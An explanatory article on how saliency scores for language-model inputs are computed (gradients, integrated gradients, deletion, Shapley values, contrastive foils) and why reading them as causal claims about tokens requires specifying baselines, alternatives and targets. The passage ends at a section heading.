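# Saliency scores and causal claims about what drives a language model's output

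## How saliency scores are computed on text

A saliency method gives each part of a neural network's input a number, called a saliency score, meant to measure how important that part is for a particular output. For a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually display the scores by shading the high-scoring words in the input text. They use these displays to look for errors in a model or to explain a single answer, and readers commonly assume that a darkly shaded word is a cause of that answer. Whether they are right depends on what the score measures, which differs between methods.

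The technique comes from image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a network gives to one class of object. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The team used maps of these derivatives to locate objects in a 2013 localisation challenge. Without training on object positions, it reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

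Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. All three of their sentiment classifiers gave "hate" a high score in "I hate the movie". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", however, a simple recurrent network gave high scores only to the second clause. It still correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause on its own as positive, so it had evidently relied on the low-scoring first clause. Li and colleagues took this as a limitation of first derivatives, which only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

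### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers (often several thousand) learned in training. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. After each layer, the model has one vector per token position, called the hidden state. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding and incorporates information from the surrounding text as it passes through the layers.

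In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information moves between positions through attention. For each position, an attention layer assigns attention weights to the positions available to it. These weights are non-negative and add up to one. The layer mixes information from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the hidden state. It does this several times in parallel, with different weights each time. People sometimes read attention weights as saliency scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warned against this for an older kind of network, in which attention was only one of several routes from an input token to an output token.

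Most language models work from left to right. The hidden state at a position can draw on that position and on earlier ones, never on later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. For every token $v$ in its vocabulary it computes a number $z_v$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

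The running example is a pair of unfinished sentences, "The angler walked to the bank and" and "The lender walked to the bank and". The ambiguous word is "bank". The cue is the token that contains the information needed to continue the sentence correctly, which is "angler" in the first sentence and "lender" in the second. "The", "to", "the" and "and" are function tokens, and "walked" is a content word that fits either sense of "bank". A real model may split "angler" into two tokens, but here each word counts as one, so each sentence has seven tokens. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state at "and", so any information from the cue must reach that position through the layers.

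A saliency score is always computed for a target output, written $S$ below. For the running pair, a sensible choice is $S = z_{\text{fished}} - z_{\text{deposited}}$, the difference between the logits of two possible next words. This difference equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. A single probability is harder to interpret because it also rises when the logits of other words fall. For the same reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the softmax probability when they generated images to maximise the score of a class.

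### Scores from the gradient

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $g_i = \partial S / \partial e_i$ be the gradient, the list of derivatives of the target output with respect to each number in that embedding. If every embedding shifts by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target output changes by approximately

$$S(e+\delta) - S(e) \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

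$$\text{GradNorm}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

The gradient norm is the fastest rate at which $S$ can change when the embedding of token $i$ moves a very short distance. The norm is never negative, so we could not tell from a high value for "angler" whether the word favours "fished" or "deposited".

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

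$$\text{GxI}_i = e_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

With $\delta_i = -e_i$, which sets the embedding of token $i$ to zero, the approximation above predicts that $S$ falls by exactly $e_i \cdot g_i$. The score is therefore a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing the embedding, based on the slope at a single point, and it can be badly wrong if $S$ curves between that point and zero. The score can be positive or negative, and a positive score for "angler" would mean a push towards "fished".

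Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The user chooses a baseline $e'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_k (e_{ik} - e'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

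In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and takes the mean. With a zero baseline and a single step at the actual input, the formula reduces to gradient × input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on learned attribution methods, points out. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to $S(e) - S(e')$, a property called completeness.

The baseline determines what the score measures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a minimal example: the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each variable receives ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first variable receives 0 and the second receives 1, although the function and its output are the same. The same is true of the angler and lender sentences. If the baseline is the "lender" sentence, six of the seven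 tokens match the input, so the factor $(e_{ik} - e'_{ik})$ gives them a score of zero and "angler" receives the whole difference in $S$. If the baseline is all zeros, every token can receive a nonzero score, including "the" and "to".

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero baseline. They conceded that it is not a valid input, but defended it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a left-to-right model has never learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information, which is a more serious problem for today's models. The paper uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens and takes the mask embedding as the baseline, since the model encountered it during training.

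An unfamiliar baseline can distort path-integrated scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which computes norm-based token scores for large language models, tried a path-integrated version of its score. In its example, this version gave disproportionately high values to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that settled the meaning. The gradients were large near the baseline, where the inputs were unlike anything in training, and they dominated the integral. However, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared.

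### Scores from removing tokens

A deletion score dispenses with derivatives. It compares the target output for the full text $x$ with the target output for the text without token $i$:

$$\text{Del}_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

A token's deletion effect is the change in the model's output when that token is removed. Removing it can mean cutting it out, which moves every later token up one position, or replacing it with a mask or other neutral token. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works where the internals are inaccessible. It can miss a token's influence when another token carries the same information. In "The angler carried his rod to the bank and", deleting either "angler" or "rod" leaves the other in place, so both deletion scores may be small even if the two words together determine the prediction.

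Shapley values address such cases by measuring a token's contribution in the company of every possible set of other tokens. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP framework on them. Let $v(A)$ be the target output when only the tokens in the set $A$ are present and the rest are absent (removed, masked or set to a baseline). With $N$ as the set of all $n$ tokens, the score of token $i$ is

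$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding token $i$ to the tokens in $A$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ in a random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding token $i$ when the tokens are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

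Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values change the variables from baseline to input one at a time and average over both orders. The output stays at zero until the second variable changes, so each variable gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

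### What the scores cost

Gradients are popular largely because they take little compute. A forward pass is one run of the model on a text. A backward pass computes the derivatives for all tokens at once and takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass.

| Score | Work for $n$ tokens | 7 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | one forward and one backward pass | 1 of each | 1 of each |
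| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward and backward passes | 20–300 of each | 20–300 of each |
| Deletion scores | $n + 1$ forward passes | 8 | 201 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ forward passes | 128 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | about $100 \times n$ forward passes | 700 | 20,000 |

For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found this range of steps sufficient to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a more strongly non-linear translation network took 100 to 1,000 steps. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact Shapley values are generally infeasible to compute for more than 20 features, so for most texts users sample random orders and accept some error. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. *ABLE* (2026), a method that compares language models by their attribution patterns, uses gradient × input because it takes little computation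 and its simple form is easy to analyze mathematically.

### From many numbers to one per token

Gradient methods produce one number for each dimension of each token's embedding, and these have to be combined into one score per token to map the text. Simonyan and colleagues did this for colour images, which have three channels per pixel, by keeping the largest absolute value of the three. How the numbers are combined matters more when there are thousands of dimensions. The two common options are a signed sum, as in the formula for gradient × input above, and a norm, which squares the entries before adding them and so discards their signs.

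The signed sum and the norm can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that the products of embedding and gradient are (0.9, −0.8) for "angler" and (0.3, 0.2) for "to". The signed sums are 0.1 and 0.5, which puts the function token "to" first. The norms are about 1.20 and 0.36, which puts the cue "angler" first. The model is the same in both cases, and the rankings differ because the large entries for "angler" nearly cancel in the sum.

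Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this choice matters in two multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the models English sentences and their translations into four languages, then checked whether matching words received similar scores. With the mean over dimensions (the signed sum divided by a constant), gradient × input reached an average rank correlation of 0.06, which is close to no relation. With the norm, it reached 0.72. For integrated gradients, the figures were 0.19 and 0.61.

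The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt this seemingly strong case for the norm. A score based only on the size of a layer's activations, which ignores the prediction, reached 0.70. Scores can evidently agree closely between translations without any link to the output being explained. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, favored the signed sum instead. They tested whether nouns that agree in number or gender with the predicted word score higher than nouns that do not, and in preliminary trials a vector norm did much worse than the signed sum. They also show that methods can produce different results even when they reduce each word's vector to a single number in the same way. For a transformer that continued "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are", the plain gradient, a version averaged over noisy copies of the input,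 and integrated gradients each scored the words differently.

### A clinical example

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) use such maps in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four language models short descriptions of 768 patients and asked them to classify each patient's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. Most prompts also stated how costly a missed case was compared with a false alarm. The main analyses test whether the models took these costs into account. The saliency maps are secondary and show a single patient under two prompts, one that doesn't mention costs and one that states that the two errors are equally costly.

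The score is a relative of gradient × input that uses hidden states in place of embeddings. For the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, it is

$$A_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}$$

where $S$ is the logarithm of the probability of HIGH divided by that of LOW. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the high-scoring tokens included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "plasma", "glucose", "148", "Hg" and "pedigree". Adding the sentence about equal costs shifted several tokens, "148" and "diabetes" among them, from the HIGH side towards LOW. In the last layer hardly any token scored at all. The architecture probably accounts for that: after the final layer only the last position feeds into the prediction, so if the hidden states come from that layer's output, as they do elsewhere in the study, every earlier token has a gradient of zero whatever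 the prompt contains.

The appendix by Liu and colleagues calls the comparison "an illustrative attribution analysis rather than a population-level statistical test" and describes each score as a local contribution under an approximation. The limitations section states that the findings "were not causal". But the results section refers to "high impact tokens" and tokens that "impacted the output", which a reader in a hurry will take as a causal finding. Liu and colleagues also disclose that, for readability, they left the chat-template tokens (the formatting markers around the text) out of the maps. The model processed those tokens, and a reader cannot tell whether they scored higher than every token shown.

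Of the seven tokens on the list, only "148" is a measurement of this patient. The others are labels and units that appear in every patient's description. A label may well matter, since 148 means little unless the model can tell that it is a glucose level. It is harder to say what "Hg", part of a unit of blood pressure, could have contributed to a verdict of HIGH, and the answer depends on what would have replaced it.

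## What a causal claim about a token has to specify

The patient's description could have given the blood pressure in a different unit instead of "Hg", without a unit, or not at all, and the model might have responded differently in each case. People who look at a saliency map seldom specify an alternative, but they still draw causal conclusions. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that scores are often "interpreted with causal lens", meaning that a reader expects changing a high-scoring token to affect the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. They add that many methods measure something less concrete. Gradient methods consider movements in embedding space, and Shapley values compare the input with an average case.

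Readers also misjudge the scores themselves. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, shaded the words at random, and asked how important a particular word had been to the model. The 7,500 ratings followed the shading, but they also depended on unrelated factors such as word length. Short words tended to get lower ratings, so a reader may overlook a high score on "to". Using bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of word length.

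Written out in full, the causal reading of a saliency map is an argument with four premises:

1. The score measures how the target output responds to the token.
2. The response to a small change predicts the response to a real one, such as deleting or exchanging the word.
3. The change that the score measures is the change the reader has in mind.
4. The token stands for the information it carries.

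Therefore, high-scoring tokens drive the output and low-scoring tokens do not.

*An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (Stevens and Su, 2020) states premise 1 almost word for word when it says that gradient × input "faithfully measures the marginal effect of each input token". A "marginal" effect, in the technical sense used here, is the effect of a very small change. Inferring the effect of an actual edit from it requires premise 2. Deletion scores don't need premise 2 because they come from an actual edit. Premise 4 can fail when the model has copied a word's information to other positions, or when the claim is about which meaning the model gives a word such as "bank".

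It makes sense to test premise 3 first, because nobody can check the others without knowing which change the claim is about. A score can also measure the effect of one change exactly and still mislead a reader who is thinking of another.

### Kinds of causal claim

The claim that "angler" drives the prediction can mean at least five things. The table applies each meaning to "The angler walked to the bank and", with invented numbers. The target output $S$ is again the logit of "fished" minus the logit of "deposited", and it equals 3 for the original sentence.

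| Claim about "angler" | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: $S$ reacts to small shifts of the word's embedding | Compute the gradient norm | 0.2 per unit of distance |
| Deletion effect: $S$ changes when the word is missing | Run "The walked to the bank and" | $S$ falls from 3 to −1, an effect of 4 |
| Replacement effect: $S$ changes when another word takes its place | Run the sentence with "lender" | $S$ falls from 3 to −4, an effect of 7 |
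| The same, with a different alternative | Run the sentence with "fisherman" | $S$ rises from 3 to 3.2, an effect of −0.2 |
| Sufficiency: the word secures the prediction whatever the rest of the sentence | Keep "angler" and vary the other words | $S$ stays above zero in 95% of the variants |
| Role of the position: information passes through it | Copy the hidden state at this position, after a middle layer, from the "lender" run | $S$ falls from 3 to −2, an effect of 5 |

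The effect of replacing a word depends on both the word and its replacement. Replacing "angler" with "lender" makes "angler" appear to determine the prediction, while replacing it with "fisherman" makes it appear irrelevant, although the model processes the original sentence identically in both cases. Deleting a word also involves choosing an alternative, though the choice is less visible. Deleting "angler" leaves "The walked to the bank and", and part of the change in $S$ may come from the broken grammar. Deleting "to" leaves the sentence grammatical but changes its meaning, since someone who "walked the bank" was probably beside a river. Deleting "to" could therefore change $S$ considerably, even though "to" carries no information about the person who was walking.

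Deleting or replacing a word tests whether it is necessary for the output, not whether it is sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures both for classifiers. To measure necessity, it changes only the feature in question and counts how often the output flips. To measure sufficiency, it keeps that feature fixed, changes the others, and compares the number of flips with the number when every feature may change. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces a similar pair of tests to Dabkowski and Gal, who distinguished the smallest region of an input that preserves a prediction from the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

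The two tests give different results when a text contains the same information twice. In the sentence about the angler who carried his rod to the bank, "angler" and "rod" may each be sufficient without being necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods based on counterfactual changes systematically miss causes of this kind. To find them, a researcher has to delete both words together or test each one for sufficiency.

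Sufficiency and necessity also have probabilistic versions, which are easy to mistake for causal ones. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a common pair, in which sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given the feature and necessity is the probability of the feature given the outcome. "Fished" might be very likely given "angler" even though most texts that continue with "fished" never mention an angler. Both probabilities describe how often words occur together, so neither establishes what a model would do if someone changed the word.

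### The word and its position

The role of a position differs most clearly from the effect of its token at "and". Both running sentences have "and" in seventh place, so this token cannot explain why one continues with "fished" and the other with "deposited". But the model predicts the continuation from the hidden state at that position. Copying this hidden state after the last layer from the "lender" run into the "angler" run lowers $S$ from 3 to −4, which is the whole difference between the sentences.

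Researchers call this operation activation patching. Mueller explains it with the inputs "The manager" and "The managers". A researcher records the activation of one component of the model on the second input, inserts it into a run on the first, and measures how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". That shift is the component's indirect effect. A large indirect effect at "and" means that information about the angler or the lender passes through that position, but it does not show that the word "and" helped produce that information.

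The effect of "angler" on the output needs its own test, even if such findings show that "angler" changes the hidden state at "bank" and that this hidden state affects the output. Mueller warns against inferring the effect from those two links, using an example credited to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects this inference to fail often in neural networks, because many components feed into each later one and information can take many routes.

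### One input or many

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state three things with every causal claim: the estimand (the exact quantity that would settle the question), the intervention class (the set of changes the claim refers to), and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish). They then sort claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is for associations, such as "prompts with 'angler' tend to continue with 'fished'". The middle rung is for the effects of interventions, such as the average change in $S$ when someone replaces "angler" in many prompts. The top rung is for counterfactual claims about a single case, such as "had this prompt contained 'lender', the model would have preferred 'deposited'".

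Counterfactual claims about a language model's input are easy to establish, because a researcher can run the model again with one word changed and everything else the same, then compare the logits. Such claims are usually the hardest to establish in other settings, such as medicine, where nobody can go back and treat a patient differently. Testing a claim about "angler" in one sentence therefore takes only one additional forward pass, but a claim about how the model treats anglers and lenders in general requires many sentences, no matter how many tokens of the first sentence a saliency map scores. Joshi and colleagues count the step from sensitivity on particular inputs to a general causal role among the common gaps between evidence and claim.

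In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals against the evidence behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they concede that these verbs may only reflect the conventions of the field. The figure therefore measures loose wording and does not show that half the findings were wrong.

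### Causes in the model and causes in the world

All the claims so far concern what happens inside a computer when its input changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates this from causation in the world by distinguishing an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The entered values cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the true features. In the clinical example, typing 90 instead of 148 could change the output from HIGH to LOW, but it would not lower the patient's glucose. Whether high glucose leads to diabetes is a medical question that no experiment on the model can answer.

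In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, some participants took feature scores to be causal. One participant, working through a health scenario, concluded from the most important factors that "you could target the biggest factors". If a factor only indicates a risk without causing it, changing that factor would change the model's output but not her health.

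Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that the results of most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about. That is right for conclusions about glucose and diabetes but seems too strict for conclusions about the model. A gradient is the derivative of a function whose inputs the researcher controls, and it correctly describes what a sufficiently small change to an embedding would do, though few readers are interested in such a change.

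Associations can nevertheless affect a score through the way it handles absent features. Janzing and colleagues take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second variable. In the data, the two variables are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. To compute Shapley values for the input (1, 1), a program has to fill in absent variables. If it uses values that fit the variable that is present, adding $x_2 = 1$ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because it implies $x_1 = 1$. Adding $x_2$ second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, ¼, even though the function never uses it. If the program draws the absent variable independently of the other, $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0.

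Janzing and colleagues recommend this second procedure because it corresponds to an intervention on the input. The choice also matters for text. A program that fills gaps with words that suit the surrounding sentence would often put "angler" back in next to "rod", and the score for "rod" would then include the effect of "angler". Filling the gap with an unrelated word avoids this but produces sentences that nobody would write, and the model may respond to them in unusual ways.

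### Why one word and not another

A reader who has settled on an alternative input may still have a different output in mind from the one the score explains. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrated this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". When they applied a standard method such as gradient × input to predictions of this kind, the highest score usually went to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But most people who ask about "barking" want to know why the model chose it over "crying" or "walking", and "from" fits all three.

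Yin and Neubig's solution was to explain the difference between the predicted word $t$ and a specified alternative $f$, which they call the foil. The target output becomes $S = z_t - z_f$. Because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, the contrastive version of gradient × input is

$$\text{GxI}^*_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial (z_t - z_f)}{\partial e_i} = \text{GxI}_i(t) - \text{GxI}_i(f)$$

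Suppose, with invented numbers, that "from" scores 2.0 for "barking" and 1.9 for "crying", while "dog" scores 0.8 and 0.1. The word "from" scores much higher than "dog" for "barking" alone, but subtracting the "crying" scores leaves 0.1 for "from" and 0.7 for "dog", because support that both outputs share cancels out. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", presumably because people are more likely to want barking to stop. The target output in the sentences about the angler and the lender is also a contrast, between "fished" and "deposited". The word "and" may be the reason for expecting a verb at all, but it adds little to the difference between those two verbs.

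Yin and Neubig tested the scores on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to identify the deciding tokens for 12 types of sentence and checked how high these tokens ranked. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, equals 1 if a deciding token always has the highest score and 0.5 if the highest-ranked deciding token always comes second. Erasure, in the table, is a deletion score calculated by setting the token's embedding to zero.

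| Score | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | | 0.59 | |

Contrastive scores did better in all six comparisons. But the sentences were short, so random scores also did quite well, and several of the gradient results were hardly better than random. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding token and the prediction, which fits the idea that plain scores are biased towards the nearest token. Contrastive scores had no clear advantage when GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability. In those cases, the model may not have relied on the grammatically decisive token, so a faithful score need not rank it first.

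Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. They were right 63.1% of the time with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. When the model had chosen the wrong word, their accuracy stayed close to 50% whatever explanation they saw. The contrast affected their opinions more than their accuracy. They called 64.9% of the contrastive erasure maps useful, compared with 46.5% of the plain ones.

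Later work also uses foils. *GrAInS* uses the model's preference between two complete answers as its target, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains language models' errors on realistic tasks by contrasting the wrong token with a plausible alternative. But a foil specifies only the alternative output, and a complete causal claim also has to specify the alternative input. A high contrastive score for "dog" concerns "barking" as opposed to "crying", but it doesn't specify whether "dog" is replaced by "baby", "puppy" or an embedding of zeros.

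### The Attribution Contract

When a language model writes a longer answer, researchers have more choices to make, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that researchers state five things along with any set of scores. Together these form an Attribution Contract, and their initials spell "SCOPE".

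| Element | What the researcher states | Choice for the running sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to be explained, such as a logit or a probability | Logit of "fished" minus logit of "deposited" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed while the scores are computed | Nothing |
| Output | The token or passage to be explained | The next word |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
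| Eligible features | Which parts of the input may receive a score | The seven words |

Nguyen illustrates the contract with a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. The model answers "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain "noir". If we score all earlier tokens, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", which the model has already written. If we hold those words fixed and score only the prompt, the scores concentrate on "black". Both sets of scores can be correct, because the first shows what helped the model predict its next token and the second shows which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", given the answer so far.

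Nguyen calls reading the first kind of map as if it were the second the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, someone is investigating an invented fact in a summary. The map puts most of the weight on the summary's preceding words and little on the source document, so the investigator concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. The map doesn't support that conclusion, because it splits the scores between the document and the model's own words. To find which passage of the document contributed to the error, the investigator would have to hold the summary fixed up to that point and score only the document. The two maps also suggest different remedies, one to the way the model generates text and the other to a passage of the source.

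Holding the answer fixed has its own drawback, because it can hide the influence that the prompt has through words the model has already written. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". If the prompt had said "table", the answer would have been "La table est noire". But with "Le chien est" held fixed, replacing "dog" with "table" may hardly affect "noir", so the test misses the influence of "dog" on the adjective's ending. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, a method that traces such influence through earlier parts of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a step-by-step method credited only the two prompt sentences that the model was using at that point. CAGE also credited a sentence the model had used earlier in its answer. The paper's explanation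 is that the model was keeping track of what it had used to avoid repeating it.

The choice of eligible features can also remove tokens from a map. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting marks from its scores to reduce noise and focus on meaningful words. This is sensible for a study of meaning, but the resulting maps can't show that punctuation has no effect on a model's output.

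The five elements leave out the alternative input. Nguyen treats the path of integrated gradients as a matter of computation, separate from the question a researcher wants to answer, and uses a baseline of zeros in his own experiments. Yet two researchers who agree on all five elements can get different scores if they use different baselines. For Janzing and colleagues, it makes sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should have been instead.

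*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) specifies both the change to the input and the outcome measured. It replaces all the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-text token and measures how much the log-probability of a stored response changes. It then divides that change into positive and negative contributions that add up to the total, using differences between the two runs instead of derivatives at the original input. A token's contribution is its share of the effect of masking all these tokens at once, not its deletion effect, since masking that token alone could have a different effect. Because the response stays fixed, the total doesn't show what the model would have written without the masked information.

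In tests with Qwen3-8B, the researchers hid relevant sentences among distracting text and measured how much of this evidence appeared among the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. Across six tasks, DeltaTrace's top tokens included 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points more of the evidence than those of FlashTrace, an earlier method. Doing well on these tasks suggests that the scores lead to the right sentences, which is a weaker claim than saying that any one token's score is correct.

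### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices by having OLMoE-1B-7B answer the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public dataset. Each answer was at most 16 tokens long. He computed integrated gradients for the logit of each generated token and summed the absolute values of the scores within each part of the input.

| Part of the input | Share of the total |
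|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| Answer generated so far | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (the general instructions before the question) | 10% |

The question received a quarter of the total saliency, less than the model's own words. More than a third went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the beginning of the text. A reader who wanted to know which words in the prompt explain the answer would find most of the saliency in the complete map on other tokens. Hiding the template tokens, as the diabetes study did in its maps, would remove the largest group in Nguyen's table from view.

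Nguyen then held the generated answer fixed by setting the baseline at its positions to their actual embeddings, which gives those positions a score of exactly zero. This took the answer out of the ranking and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.63, and the two lists of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens shared 56% of their entries on average.

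The choice of score had an effect of similar size, even for the same generated token. The rankings for its logit and its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, those for its logit and its probability 0.62, and those for its log-probability and its probability 0.47. The last figure is surprising at first, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. For gradient × input, the switch could not change the ranking at all, since

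$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = p\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial e_i}$$

and the factor $p$ is the same for every token. Integrated gradients, however, average over a path on which $p$ changes. With the probability as the score, points where the model already considers the word likely count for more. With the log-probability, points near the baseline keep their full weight.

The results also include a warning that integrated gradients can miss part of the change in output in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a component called the router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks. Along the path from the baseline to the actual input, the router can switch subnetworks, which makes the output jump. Suppose $S$ rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps by 3 halfway. The total change is 4, but the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients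 find only 1 and miss 75% of the change.

Nguyen found gaps of this size in practice. On 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When he fixed the router's choices to those for the actual input, the discrepancy fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. A programming error is unlikely to explain the gaps, because his code reproduced the exact result almost perfectly on a linear model. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models also showed large, irregular discrepancies. On Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, the discrepancy generally shrank with more steps and reached 13% at 2,048. But Steerling-8B differs from OLMoE in many other ways, so its way of generating text may not be the reason.

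Fixing the router makes the sums more accurate, but the scores then leave out part of a token's effect. If someone replaces "angler" with "lender" in the prompt, the routing can change, and that change is part of the effect of the replacement. The discrepancies also make the percentages in the table less certain, because they are shares of scores that may not add up to the change they are meant to explain. Some of the differences between rankings could also come from numerical instability. The answers were short, and the model's own words might have a larger share in longer ones.

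The rankings still did better than random order in two tests. They did so for 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen removed the highest-scoring tokens first, and for 78% when he instead revealed tokens one by one. These results correlated only weakly with how well the scores added up (−0.26 for removal and −0.22 for revealing). In both tests, tokens could be removed or revealed in the prompt and in the answer so far. The results support the scores as an account of what helped the model predict its next token, but a ranking could pass these tests even if it ranked the words of the question in the wrong order.

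## Why the word that carries the information can score low

A gradient measures how the output responds when an embedding moves a very short distance, but exchanging "angler" for "lender" moves it a long way. Premise 2 of the causal reading is that the response to the short move predicts the response to the long one. This premise can fail even in a model with only two inputs. In the same model, methods that don't rely on the slope at a single point can also give the decisive word the lower score.

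### A toy version of the bank sentences

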